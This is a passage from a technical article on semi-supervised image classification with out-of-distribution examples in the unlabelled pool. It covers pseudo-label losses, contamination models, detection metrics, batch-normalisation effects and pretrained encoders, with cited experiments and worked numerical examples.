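# Detecting out-of-distribution examples in unlabelled data with a learned representation, and what this does for semi-supervised learning

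## Semi-supervised learning and the problem of unlabelled data that do not match

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small set of labelled examples and a much larger set of unlabelled ones. Labelling is expensive because a person has to look at every example, and in medicine that person may be a doctor, whereas unlabelled images can be collected with little effort. Unlabelled data still carry information about the task. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver, Odena and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two crescent-shaped clouds of points, only a few of them labelled. The labelled points alone leave the border between the two classes ambiguous. Adding the unlabelled points makes the crescents visible, and a good method can then place the border in the gap between them.

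All of this assumes that the unlabelled points belong to one crescent or the other. Oliver and colleagues tested what happens when such an assumption fails, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a classifier to tell apart the six animal classes (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse), with 400 labelled pictures of each. The other four classes are vehicles. The unlabelled pool, meaning all the unlabelled examples used in training, always drew on four classes, and they varied how many of the four were animals. A deer in this pool is an in-class example because its true class is among the labelled ones, while a truck is out-of-class. With enough vehicles in the pool, training on it could make the classifier worse than training on the 2,400 labelled pictures alone.

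Most benchmarks cannot reveal this, because researchers build them by removing most of the labels from a fully labelled dataset, which guarantees that the unlabelled pool holds the right classes. Unlabelled data collected in practice may contain other classes. Oliver and colleagues give the example of training a model to recognise ten faces from a few photographs of each and a large collection of photographs of random people, hardly any of whom will be one of the ten. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of images crawled from the internet by keyword, which usually cover broader concepts than the labels do. Checking the pool by hand would solve the problem, but semi-supervised learning is meant to avoid that work.

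### The training loss

Much of the work on this problem starts from a loss that Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, introduced. It has two terms. The one for labelled data is the ordinary loss for classification:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(y_b,\; p(y \mid \alpha(x_b))\big)$$

Here $x_b$ is one of $B$ labelled images in a batch, $y_b$ is its label, and $\alpha$ is a weak random alteration (on most datasets a horizontal flip half the time, and a shift of up to 12.5%). $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is just minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class. The term for unlabelled data is

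$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big[\max(q_b) \ge \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat q_b,\; p(y \mid \mathcal{A}(u_b))\big)$$

where $u_b$ is an unlabelled image, $q_b$ holds the model's class probabilities for a weakly altered copy of it, and $\hat q_b$ is the class with the highest of those probabilities. That class is the pseudo-label: a label that the model assigns and then trains on. $\mathcal{A}$ is a strong alteration that distorts the image heavily and blanks out a patch of it. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the model's confidence, its highest probability, reaches the threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$. Sohn and colleagues used $\tau = 0.95$, $\lambda_u = 1$ and seven unlabelled images for each labelled one ($\mu = 7$) on every dataset except ImageNet.

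Suppose an unlabelled picture shows a deer. The model gives the weakly altered copy a probability of 0.97 for "deer", which clears the threshold, so "deer" becomes the pseudo-label. It gives the strongly altered copy only 0.60 for "deer". The loss is $-\ln 0.60 \approx 0.51$, and the training step pushes that 0.60 upwards. If the weak copy had scored 0.80, below the threshold, the picture would have contributed nothing in this step, though it might later, since the model's confidence tends to rise during training. This works very well when the unlabelled pictures come from the same classes as the labelled ones. Sohn and colleagues reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, and 88.61% with 40.

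Suppose an unlabelled image shows a truck. The classifier has six outputs whose probabilities sum to one, and none of the six means "something else". If the weak copy gets 0.96 for "horse", the loss trains the model to call the truck a horse. The threshold may not prevent this, because a model can be confident about things it has never met. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a network to recognise surgical instruments and found that its "grasper" predictions had a mean confidence of 79% on the kind of footage it was trained for, and 94% on footage of robotic instruments from a different operation.

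### What a pool can contain

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, describe the unlabelled data that a deployed classifier meets with a formula from the statistician Peter Huber's 1964 work on contaminated samples, and Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, use the same one. For a training pool it reads

$$P_{\text{pool}} = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}$$

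$P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution that the labelled images come from, $P_{\text{out}}$ is some other distribution, and $\pi$ is the contamination rate. Each image in the unlabelled pool is drawn independently from $P_{\text{out}}$ with probability $\pi$ and from $P_{\text{in}}$ otherwise, so a pool of 10,000 images with $\pi = 0.3$ holds about 3,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. The OOD images are not marked, and $\pi$ is usually unknown too.

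The formula groups together quite different ways in which unlabelled data can depart from the labelled data. The most obvious is the presence of new classes, like the vehicles among the animals.

A pool can also hold the right classes in the wrong proportions, such as thousands of dogs and a few dozen frogs when the labelled set has equal numbers of each. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) formalises the case where the proportions of the known classes may change and one new class appears only in the unlabelled data, while the images within each known class follow the same distribution in both sets. Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, study a similar combination and observe that the common classes come to dominate the feature space and squeeze the rare ones together. A detector fitted to such a pool can easily mistake a rare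 class for a cluster of outliers, even though none of its images is unusual on its own.

Unlabelled data can also contain the same classes as the labelled data but come from another source. *Improving Semi-supervised Deep Learning by using Automatic Thresholding* (2022) studies COVID-19 detection from chest X-rays, using unlabelled pools of healthy patients' images from various hospitals and clinics. An earlier study of the same task, *Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection* (2021), found that strong mismatch reduced accuracy by almost 30%. Such mismatch arises even when nobody mixes datasets on purpose, because hospitals update and replace their scanners, and different centres use different models and settings. This is the premise of *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark built on cancer patients' CT scans.

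Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, therefore split the outside part of the mixture in two:

$$P_{\text{pool}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{out}}^{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{out}}^{\text{semantic}}$$

In the driving example, the labelled data show cars in sunshine. A car in snow belongs to the covariate part because its class is the same but it looks different, and a deer belongs to the semantic part because its class is new. The classifier should label the snowy car correctly and give the deer no label. Even this version has no term for changes in class proportions.

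### Distance, AUROC and FPR95

Sorting an unlabelled pool requires a measure of how far each image is from the labelled ones, and pixel distance is a poor one. Shifting a photograph of a dog sideways by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value, but the photograph still shows a dog. Conversely, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that an example can be close to the others in pixel space but far from them in the space that a neural network has learned.

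That learned space is the representation, and the network that maps inputs into it is the encoder. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, the encoder $\Phi$ turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $z = \Phi(x)$, and a last layer turns $z$ into class probabilities. The encoder is usually trained beforehand on a large collection of other images. A simple distance score starts with a prototype for each class, which is the average feature vector of its labelled images. The 400 labelled frogs give one prototype, and the other five animals give one each. An unlabelled image's score is the distance from its feature vector to the nearest prototype. A filter then accepts images that score below a threshold and rejects or down-weights the rest.

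Two metrics measure how well a score separates inliers from outliers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen outlier as more unusual than a randomly chosen inlier. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of outliers wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the inliers.

Suppose twenty animal pictures have distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five vehicles have distances 12.5, 18.5, 21, 25 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair a vehicle with an animal. The vehicle at 12.5 is further out than 12 of the animals, the one at 18.5 is further out than 18, and the other three are each further out than all 20. That puts 90 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 90%, where chance would give 50%. Accepting 95% of the animals requires a threshold of 19, which also accepts two of the five vehicles,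 so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the contamination rate $\pi$, but the purity of the images accepted for training depends on it heavily. With $\pi = 0.3$, this filter, which has an AUROC of 90%, keeps 6,650 animals and 1,200 vehicles from the pool of 10,000 images, so about 15% of the accepted images are vehicles. With $\pi = 0.7$, the same filter accepts a set that is about half vehicles.

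A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a score has detected a difference that matters for the labels. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network on one type of MRI scan to tell healthy brains from those of Alzheimer's patients. They held back scans from one scanner model and scans of a second MRI type, all with the same two diagnoses. A score based on the distance to the nearest training examples separated the held-back scans from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 98.78%, and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of each class, reached 96.31%. A filter built on either score would discard nearly all of the held-back scans, even though they belong to the classes the network was trained on. On microscope images of cells, however, where the held-back images differed mainly in the imaging device, the nearest-neighbour score reached only 57.97%, little better than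 chance.

Detectors show the same weakness on natural photographs. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), three modern detectors each rated one image as more normal than 99% of a set of pictures from new classes. A modest change to the image's appearance, which altered neither its class nor the model's prediction, cut that figure to 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% for the three detectors. Detection also depends on what the encoder learned beforehand. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), networks trained to recognise which scanner produced a fetal ultrasound image detected shifts in image quality better than networks trained on three other tasks.

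Researchers disagree about whether such a reaction is a fault. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution because a model should still recognise it as a dog, and *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises detectors for rejecting images of that kind. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends rejecting images when the shift is severe enough to make the model's output unreliable. Gutbrod and colleagues agree in the case of medicine, where training data are often too scarce for a model to learn to cope with such shifts.

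Whether to keep shifted images in a training pool probably depends on where the classifier will be used. If it has to work at the second hospital, that hospital's scans are the most valuable data in the pool. An experiment by Bai and colleagues gives an idea of how much accuracy can be lost by rejecting such data. They mixed handwritten digits with corrupted versions of the digits (30% of the pool) and pictures of clothing (40%), then applied the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, which trains a detector to label as much of the pool as possible out-of-distribution. The classifier scored 97.88% on clean digits and 88.10% on corrupted ones. Adding a margin around the labelled data, so that the detector treated nearby images as in-distribution, raised the score on corrupted digits to 96.51%.

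### The labels-only yardstick

An unlabelled pool is useful only if a method that uses it beats the labels-only baseline, a model with the same starting weights trained on the labelled examples alone. Guo and colleagues also require that the method should not do worse than this baseline, however bad the pool is.

The comparison can easily be biased by accident if the baseline is tuned less than the semi-supervised methods. Oliver and colleagues gave the baseline and each semi-supervised method the same tuning budget of 1,000 trials. Earlier researchers had reported that, with one of these methods, the unlabelled data cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.85% to 12.36%. With equal tuning, the error fell only from 20.26% to 16.37%, so much of the apparent benefit had come from an under-tuned baseline.

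Starting weights matter just as much. When Oliver and colleagues pretrained their network on ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and fine-tuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, its error rate was 12.09%, against 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method trained from scratch. So if a method filters its pool with a pretrained encoder but is compared with a baseline that starts from random weights, any gain from pretraining will be mistaken for an effect of the filter. This problem is worse with modern encoders. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned two large pretrained vision models on a few labels per class and found that this often matched or beat semi-supervised training of the same models. *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (2025) reports similar results for models pretrained on images and text,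 except where the images have low resolution or no clear semantic structure.

Small differences in error are also weak evidence that one method is better than another. Oliver and colleagues calculated that estimating a model's error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled validation examples, which a project short of labels will not have.

### Three goals under one name

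Papers on unlabelled data with unknown classes have different goals, though they often use the same terms. Some aim to improve accuracy on the known classes, and the deciding test for these is whether the method beats a baseline trained only on the labelled data. A filter can be quite inaccurate and still be useful for this purpose.

Others want the finished model to detect new classes at test time. Katz-Samuels and colleagues use the unlabelled mixture for this, as do Abbas and colleagues, and both groups report the detector's error rates alongside the classifier's accuracy. A method can achieve one of these goals without the other. A classifier trained on a perfectly cleaned pool still has only six outputs, all animals, so it will label a truck as an animal. A detector that learns to reject the trucks and ships in the pool may later be given furniture, which it was not trained to reject.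 For this reason, Katz-Samuels and colleagues keep the outliers in the training mixture separate from those at test time. Results from the detection literature may not carry over to an unlabelled pool because, as Guo and colleagues point out, detection methods typically assume plenty of labelled data or an accurate classifier to begin with.

The remaining goal is to discover the new classes and sort their members into groups, or even name them. Researchers call this open-world semi-supervised learning or generalised category discovery. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, distinguishes it from robust semi-supervised learning, which rejects the novel classes in the pool instead of clustering them. Clusters have no names, so evaluators match them to the true classes afterwards using a labelled test set. *SECOS* (2026) criticises this practice because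 real users seldom have such a set. Filtering a pool requires much less, because it doesn't involve working out whether the rejected pictures show trucks or ships.

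## How out-of-class examples damage pseudo-label training

If a set of unlabelled animal images also contains a truck, the pseudo-label that the truck receives can harm training. In many networks, having the truck in the same batch as the animals also does harm, even if its pseudo-label is left out of the loss.

### From one wrong label to many

A classifier trained on six animal classes has to label a truck as one of those animals. *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* (2023) treats this forced choice as a safety risk as well as a cause of lower accuracy.

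Pseudo-label training relies on a confidence threshold to keep out-of-class examples out of the loss, but confidence detects them poorly when labels are few. *Multi-Task Curriculum Framework for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Yu, Ikami and colleagues, 2020) tested confidence as an outlier detector with 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Against scene photographs from LSUN, the AUROC was 54.34%, close to the 50% expected from chance. Against two kinds of random noise it was 45.43% and 32.41%, so the network was usually more confident about the noise than about the CIFAR-10 photographs. The worst result was an AUROC of 2.79%, for a network that reads house numbers. When a noise image was paired with a house-number image, the network was more confident about the noise about 97 times in 100.

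Suppose a truck has cleared the threshold with the pseudo-label "horse". Let $z$ be its feature vector and $w_k$ the last layer's weights for class $k$, so that the class's score before the softmax is $w_k \cdot z$. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that score is $p_k - 1$ for the pseudo-label and $p_k$ for every other class. A training step of size $\eta$ on this image alone therefore makes these changes:

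$$w_{\text{horse}} \leftarrow w_{\text{horse}} + \eta\,(1-p_{\text{horse}})\,z, \qquad w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\,p_k\,z \quad (k \ne \text{horse})$$

Suppose the strongly altered copy gets probabilities of 0.60 for "horse" and 0.40 for "deer", with $\eta = 0.03$ and $z \cdot z = 10$. The horse score rises by 0.12, the deer score falls by 0.12, and the probability of "horse" goes from 0.60 to about 0.66.

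The step also changes the scores of other images. A second truck might have similar features, with a dot product of 8 between its features and the first truck's. If its weakly altered copy scored 0.945 for "horse", just under the threshold of 0.95, it now scores 0.954 and will enter the loss as a horse in the next round. The "horse" score also rises slightly for a real deer whose features overlap with the truck's, perhaps because it stands on a road, and this is how accuracy on the known classes suffers. The loss also trains the encoder to move the truck's features towards the horse weights and away from the deer weights.

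This loop is called confirmation bias. The model trains on its own predictions, becomes more confident in them, and then produces more of the same. It can happen with in-class images too, but there the labelled data counteract it. If the model starts classifying deer as horses, the loss on the 400 labelled deer pushes it the other way. The labelled set contains no trucks, so it provides no such correction for truck images.

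A network can also become more confident without its guesses getting better. Oliver and colleagues trained a small network on the two crescents with entropy minimisation, a loss that rewards confidence on every unlabelled point, whatever class the network picks. After 1,000 steps the network was extremely confident everywhere, although its decision boundary cut through the crescents. It could become this confident just by making its output scores larger. Pseudo-labelling also rewards confidence, but only on points above the threshold. This is a good reason to compute a filter's distance score with an encoder that the pseudo-labels do not update.

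### Outliers near the border

*Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data* (Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2020) examines which outliers do the most damage. It also uses two crescents, with six labelled points and 2,000 unlabelled ones, and adds outliers either far from the border between the classes or close to it. The example method is virtual adversarial training (VAT), which finds the tiny change to an input that would alter the prediction most and trains the network to keep its prediction the same under that change.

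Far outliers did not hurt a plain network's accuracy, which was 100% whether they made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the unlabelled pool. The labels-only baseline scored 84.4%. With outliers near the border, accuracy was 87.3%, 83.4% and 82.4% at the same three rates, so at 50% and 75%, adding the unlabelled data gave lower accuracy than using the labels alone.

The likely reason is that far outliers leave the gap between the crescents empty, so the decision boundary can still settle there, whereas outliers inside the gap fill it and the boundary ends up somewhere else.

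### The batch-normalisation route

The result for far outliers reversed when Zhao and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks. Accuracy fell to 60.7% at a contamination rate of 25%. At the higher rates it fell to 50%, which is chance level with two classes.

A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the current batch:

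$$\text{BN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer works well if everything in the batch comes from similar distributions. If a share $\pi$ of the batch consists of outliers whose mean lies a distance $d$ from the inliers' mean, the statistics become

$$\mu = \mu_{\text{in}} + \pi d, \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-\pi)\,\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \pi\,\sigma_{\text{out}}^2 + \pi(1-\pi)\,d^2$$

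Zhao and colleagues prove the case $\pi = 0.5$, where the mean moves by half the distance between the two groups.

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 among animals, and mean 10 and variance 1 among trucks. Ignoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$, batch normalization leaves two animals with values of −1 and +1 unchanged in a clean batch. If trucks make up 10% of the batch, the mean is 1, the variance is 10, and the two animals' values become about −0.63 and 0. The difference between them shrinks from 2 to 0.63, or to 0.39 if trucks make up half the batch. Later layers then have a much smaller difference to use in telling a deer from a horse, and it shrinks further as the outliers get further away. At test time the network uses running averages of the mean and variance from training, so the distortion can persist even if the test set contains no trucks.

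Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on handwritten digits, with 100 labels and a pool that was half outliers. The far outliers were pictures of clothing, and the outliers near the border were blends of two digits from different classes. They tested both VAT and the Π-model, which trains a network to give the same output for two random alterations of an image.

| Accuracy (%) | No outliers | Clothing (far) | Blended digits (near) |
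|---|---|---|---|
| VAT, with batch normalisation | 97.2 | 75.0 | 89.9 |
| VAT, without | 97.1 | 97.0 | 95.4 |
| Π-model, with batch normalisation | 95.3 | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| Π-model, without | 95.3 | 95.2 | 91.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that outliers near the border do more harm than far ones in most cases. Their table supports this for networks without batch normalisation, but in networks with it, far outliers did more harm, by a wide margin for VAT.

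Batch normalisation probably explains a result of Yu and colleagues that otherwise looks contradictory. They used a Wide ResNet, which normally contains batch normalisation, and found that random noise did more damage than photographs. When they used CIFAR-10's own vehicles as outliers among its animals, accuracy dropped by only about 3%. They did not test the effect of batch normalisation, so this explanation remains a guess.

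A common remedy, which Oliver and colleagues used, is to stop unlabelled data from updating the running averages. On the crescents this helped only partly, and accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.0% as contamination rose from 25% to 75%. Zhao and colleagues report the same figures for far and near outliers, which may be a copying error. Their own remedy weights each example when computing the mean and variance. Weights of 1 for inliers and 0 for outliers recover the clean statistics exactly, but choosing those weights requires knowing which images are outliers.

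If a filter only sets the loss of a rejected out-of-class image to zero, the image can still affect the batch normalisation statistics. The same can happen in FixMatch (Sohn et al.), which computes predictions for unlabelled images below its confidence threshold but leaves them out of the loss. The filter has to remove rejected images from the batch, or reduce their weight in the statistics as well as in the loss.

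### How much accuracy falls

Researchers took up the problem largely because of the animal-and-vehicle experiment of Oliver and colleagues, who measured mismatch as the share of the unlabelled pool's four classes that were vehicles. All the methods they studied got worse as the mismatch grew. They ran each setting five times and plotted the errors but did not tabulate them. They did not re-tune the methods at each mismatch level, and they acknowledge that doing so might have narrowed the gap to the baseline trained only on labelled data. *RealMix* (2019) used the same design to test Mean Teacher and MixMatch. Both beat the baseline when the mismatch was limited but did far worse than it at 75% and 100%.

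One flaw in this design is that every vehicle class added to the pool replaces an animal class. At 75% mismatch only one animal class is left, so some of the lost accuracy may come from the missing animals. Even at 0% mismatch, the pool holds only four of the six labelled classes.

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by adding LSUN scenes as outliers to a fixed pool of 44,750 CIFAR-10 images. Using 250 labels, they compared MixMatch with their own method, which adds a filter to it. MixMatch gives every unlabelled image a sharpened guess at its label and blends labelled and unlabelled images together. The filter is a second output that scores how likely an image is to be an outlier. The method initially treats every unlabelled image as an outlier and corrects these scores during training.

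| Outliers added | Contamination rate | MixMatch, no filter (%) | MixMatch with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 88.16 | 84.82 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 82.98 | 86.20 |
| 10,000 | 18% | 76.32 | 86.65 |
| 20,000 | 31% | 70.30 | 85.83 |

MixMatch scored 87.65% on a pool with no outliers, so 2,000 outliers did no measurable damage, while 20,000 lowered accuracy by about 17 points. The filter kept accuracy near 86% at the three higher outlier levels but lowered it by 3.3 points at the lowest. Yu and colleagues attribute this loss to the threshold, which an automatic rule sets by splitting the scores into two groups. The rule misplaces the cut when one group is tiny. Filtering a nearly clean pool by this method will probably reduce accuracy.

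More labels make the damage much smaller. With 10,000 LSUN outliers, unfiltered MixMatch fell 11.3 points short of its clean-pool accuracy at 250 labels, 3.6 points at 1,000 and 2.1 points at 4,000. These experiments compare MixMatch only with its own clean-pool results, so they do not show whether it did worse than a model trained only on the labelled data.

He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, did include that baseline. They criticised the fixed-size design for the reason given above and instead kept the in-class part of the pool constant. Their CIFAR-10 test has five known classes, five unknown classes and 100 labels in total. The scripts in the code repository *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on SSL Model* set the in-class part to a fifth of the available images, or 5,000.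 He and colleagues then added up to 25,000 images of the unknown classes, averaging three runs at each level. The labels-only baseline scored 61.7%.

| Accuracy (%) | No outliers | 5,000 outliers | 25,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 54.7 | 36.5 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 72.3 | 44.0 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 71.7 | 63.8 |
| MixMatch | 73.1 | 70.8 | 67.6 |
| Filter of Yu and colleagues | 77.2 | 74.3 | 69.2 |
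| UASD | 61.8 | 61.9 | 61.8 |

FreeMatch and FlexMatch are variants of FixMatch with adjustable thresholds, and UASD is designed to withstand unknown classes. In this experiment, 13 of the 15 methods lost accuracy when the number of outliers rose from zero to 25,000, and six of them finished below the labels-only baseline. The other two, UASD and ICT, held steady, but they seem to have been safe because they made little use of the unlabelled data, since they barely beat the baseline even on a clean pool. He et al. conclude that unknown classes do not necessarily harm semi-supervised learning and can even help, which is true in some cases but was not the usual result here.

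He and colleagues also showed that a shortage of in-class images is harmful in itself. With the number of outliers fixed, FixMatch scored 41.9% when the pool held no in-class images and 60.3% when it held all that were available. The earlier experiments, which kept the pool the same size, had therefore mixed two real effects. The FixMatch figures need some caution because in this set-up it failed to beat the baseline even on a clean pool. It did very well in the tests of Sohn and colleagues, which had more labels and a much larger pool.

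The effect varies a good deal between datasets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, FixMatch fell only from 28.2% to 25.4%, but all the methods scored below 30% there and had little accuracy to lose. Most methods hardly changed on tabular forest data, and on news texts accuracy rose and fell by ten points or more without a clear trend. The drop was much larger on CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes and 1,000 labels, where FixMatch fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, against 42.2% for the labels-only baseline. The filter of Yu and colleagues, the best method on CIFAR-10 at the highest contamination, scored just 24.8% on CIFAR-100 before any outliers were added. He and colleagues did not run plain MixMatch on that dataset, so it is unclear whether the filter or the method beneath it caused the low score. The filter may have contributed, since it has to learn what an outlier looks like from scratch, using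 the same few labels as the classifier.

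## What the pretrained representation separates

When there are only a few classes, very little of what a network computes about an image can affect its confidence. The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores, and six animal classes have five independent differences. If the network describes each image with 512 features, only five directions in that space affect the probabilities. A truck whose features differ from a horse's only in the other 507 directions gets exactly the same probabilities as the horse, but a distance computed on all 512 features still separates them.

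Having few labels also leads to poor features. A network trained from random weights on 24 labelled pictures of animals can lower its loss with any feature that happens to sort those pictures correctly, such as background colour, and learning a feature for wheels would not lower the loss. Some detectors rely on a classifier trained to give well-calibrated confidence, but Park, Yun and colleagues (2021) argue in *OpenCoS* that so few labels are not enough to train one. They train the encoder on all the images without labels, and use the labels only afterwards to compute the class prototypes. Four pictures of deer are enough for a rough average, but learning which features matter takes thousands of pictures, which do not need labels.

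However, the distance depends on the encoder's features, so no distance score will separate trucks from horses if the encoder puts them in the same place. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such a distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from another distribution.

### Contrastive learning on the pool itself

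Park and colleagues train their encoder with SimCLR, a contrastive method from 2020. It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, so there are $2N$ copies. For copy $i$, whose partner from the same image is copy $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,j}/T)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(s_{i,k}/T)}, \qquad s_{i,k}=\frac{g(z_i)\cdot g(z_k)}{\lVert g(z_i)\rVert\,\lVert g(z_k)\rVert}$$

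and training minimises its average over all the copies. Here $z_i$ is the encoder's feature vector for copy $i$, and $g$ is a small two-layer network on top of the encoder. The similarity $s_{i,k}$ is the cosine of the angle between two outputs of $g$, so their lengths do not matter. The numerator rewards similarity between the two copies of one image, which trains the encoder to disregard whatever the alterations change. The denominator runs over every other copy in the batch, and it penalises similarity to all the other images. The temperature $T$ sets how much of that penalty falls on the most similar ones.

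In an example batch of four images, with two copies of each and a temperature of 0.5, one copy of a truck has similarity 0.9 to its partner, 0.8 to both copies of a horse, and 0.3 to the remaining four copies. The loss for this copy is $\ln(23.24/6.05) \approx 1.35$. Its gradient pushes the truck away from each horse copy about 2.7 times as hard as from each of the other four, even though a classifier trained on animals would have no reason to separate trucks from horses.

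The loss does not use class labels, so it would push two different trucks apart just as readily. Images of similar things still tend to end up close together, probably because an encoder that has to recognise a picture from any altered version of it comes to depend on features that similar objects share. Using a pool of pictures from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs in 200 classes), Park and colleagues turned each outlier's similarities to the ten prototypes into probabilities. A gazelle came out as about 78% deer, while a pizza got roughly 10% for every class. The pizza is easy to reject, but the gazelle is a near outlier, which a good representation puts next to the deer.

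### Encoders trained on outside images

The alternative is to download an encoder already trained on a large public collection. The oldest kind learns from labels, typically those of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its loss pulls together the representations of all pictures with the same label.

DINO (2021) uses self-distillation, which needs no labels. It trains a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network that is given a different crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2 (2023) adds a second task, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for patches of the picture that are masked in the student's input. DINOv3 (2025) is a larger successor.

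CLIP (2021) learns from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Its loss resembles SimCLR's, with the caption in place of the second copy, so each picture has to match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. A caption such as "a bird on a branch" does not reward the encoder for recording the species. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute CLIP's weakness on fine distinctions to this, and DINOv2's strength to the hidden-patch task.

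### What each kind of pretraining learns about the outliers

Pretraining on the contaminated pool exposes the encoder to the outliers it will later have to separate. It also suits images unlike those in public collections, such as CT scans. But the training objective matters a lot. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried deep clustering, which repeatedly sorts the features into groups and trains the encoder to predict each picture's group. With CIFAR-10 pictures alone, FPR95 was 89.53%, which is already very poor. Adding a mixed pool of Tiny-ImageNet pictures raised it to 91.15% and cut classification accuracy from 64.88% to 59.02%. They suggest that the clustering puts inliers and outliers in the same group, and training then draws them closer together. After they filtered the in-class images out of the pool and trained the network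 to give flat predictions on the rest, adding clustering lowered FPR95 from 40.93% to 36.22%.

SimCLR does not assign groups, so it avoids this failure. I would not treat the two studies as a direct comparison of the objectives, since their labelled sets and networks differ.

When an encoder is pretrained on outside data, that data may include the outlier classes. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, using encoders pretrained on ImageNet. They froze each encoder and trained only a last layer on CIFAR-10. The outliers were held-out ImageNet photographs of classes not in CIFAR-10. With an encoder trained on ImageNet's labels, the classifier's confidence detected these outliers with an AUROC of 95.77%. With the same architecture trained by MoCo v2, a contrastive method, the AUROC was 69.39%, although the two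 classifiers were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10. With CLIP it was 61.06%. When CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes, MoCo v2 fell to 49.23%, which is about chance. When the outliers were shrunken scene pictures, which look unlike ImageNet's, the supervised and MoCo v2 encoders differed by less than three points on CIFAR-10.

Miyai and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels used in supervised pretraining. Supervised pretraining groups the images of each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, including the classes that later appear as outliers. The outlier clusters lie outside the regions that the last layer assigns to known classes. Contrastive pretraining leaves the same outlier images scattered, and some of them fall inside those regions.

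The pretrained features themselves separated out-of-distribution examples well. When Miyai and colleagues dropped the last layer and measured the distance to the nearest labelled examples, MoCo v2's score rose from 69.39% to 100.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.23% to 100.00% on CIFAR-100. However, a measure of blur might have done as well, because CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, while the ImageNet photographs are sharp. Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs of objects, is a fairer test. There, distance scored 96.36% against 85.36% for confidence, a smaller but more believable gain.

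An encoder that has seen many trucks in pretraining is more likely to keep them apart from horses, which helps when the goal is just to remove trucks from an unlabelled pool. But this overlap with the pretraining data makes benchmark results harder to interpret. *Beyond Proposals* (2026), which uses a frozen DINOv3 to help detect unknown objects, acknowledges that the encoder may have seen the "unknown" categories in pretraining, and that a strict test would need an audit of the pretraining images or an encoder trained without those classes. Benchmark outliers are mostly everyday things that a web-scale collection is bound to contain. A rare lesion or an unusual machine part may not be in it, so benchmark results probably overstate how well a filter will handle such cases.

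### How the encoders compare

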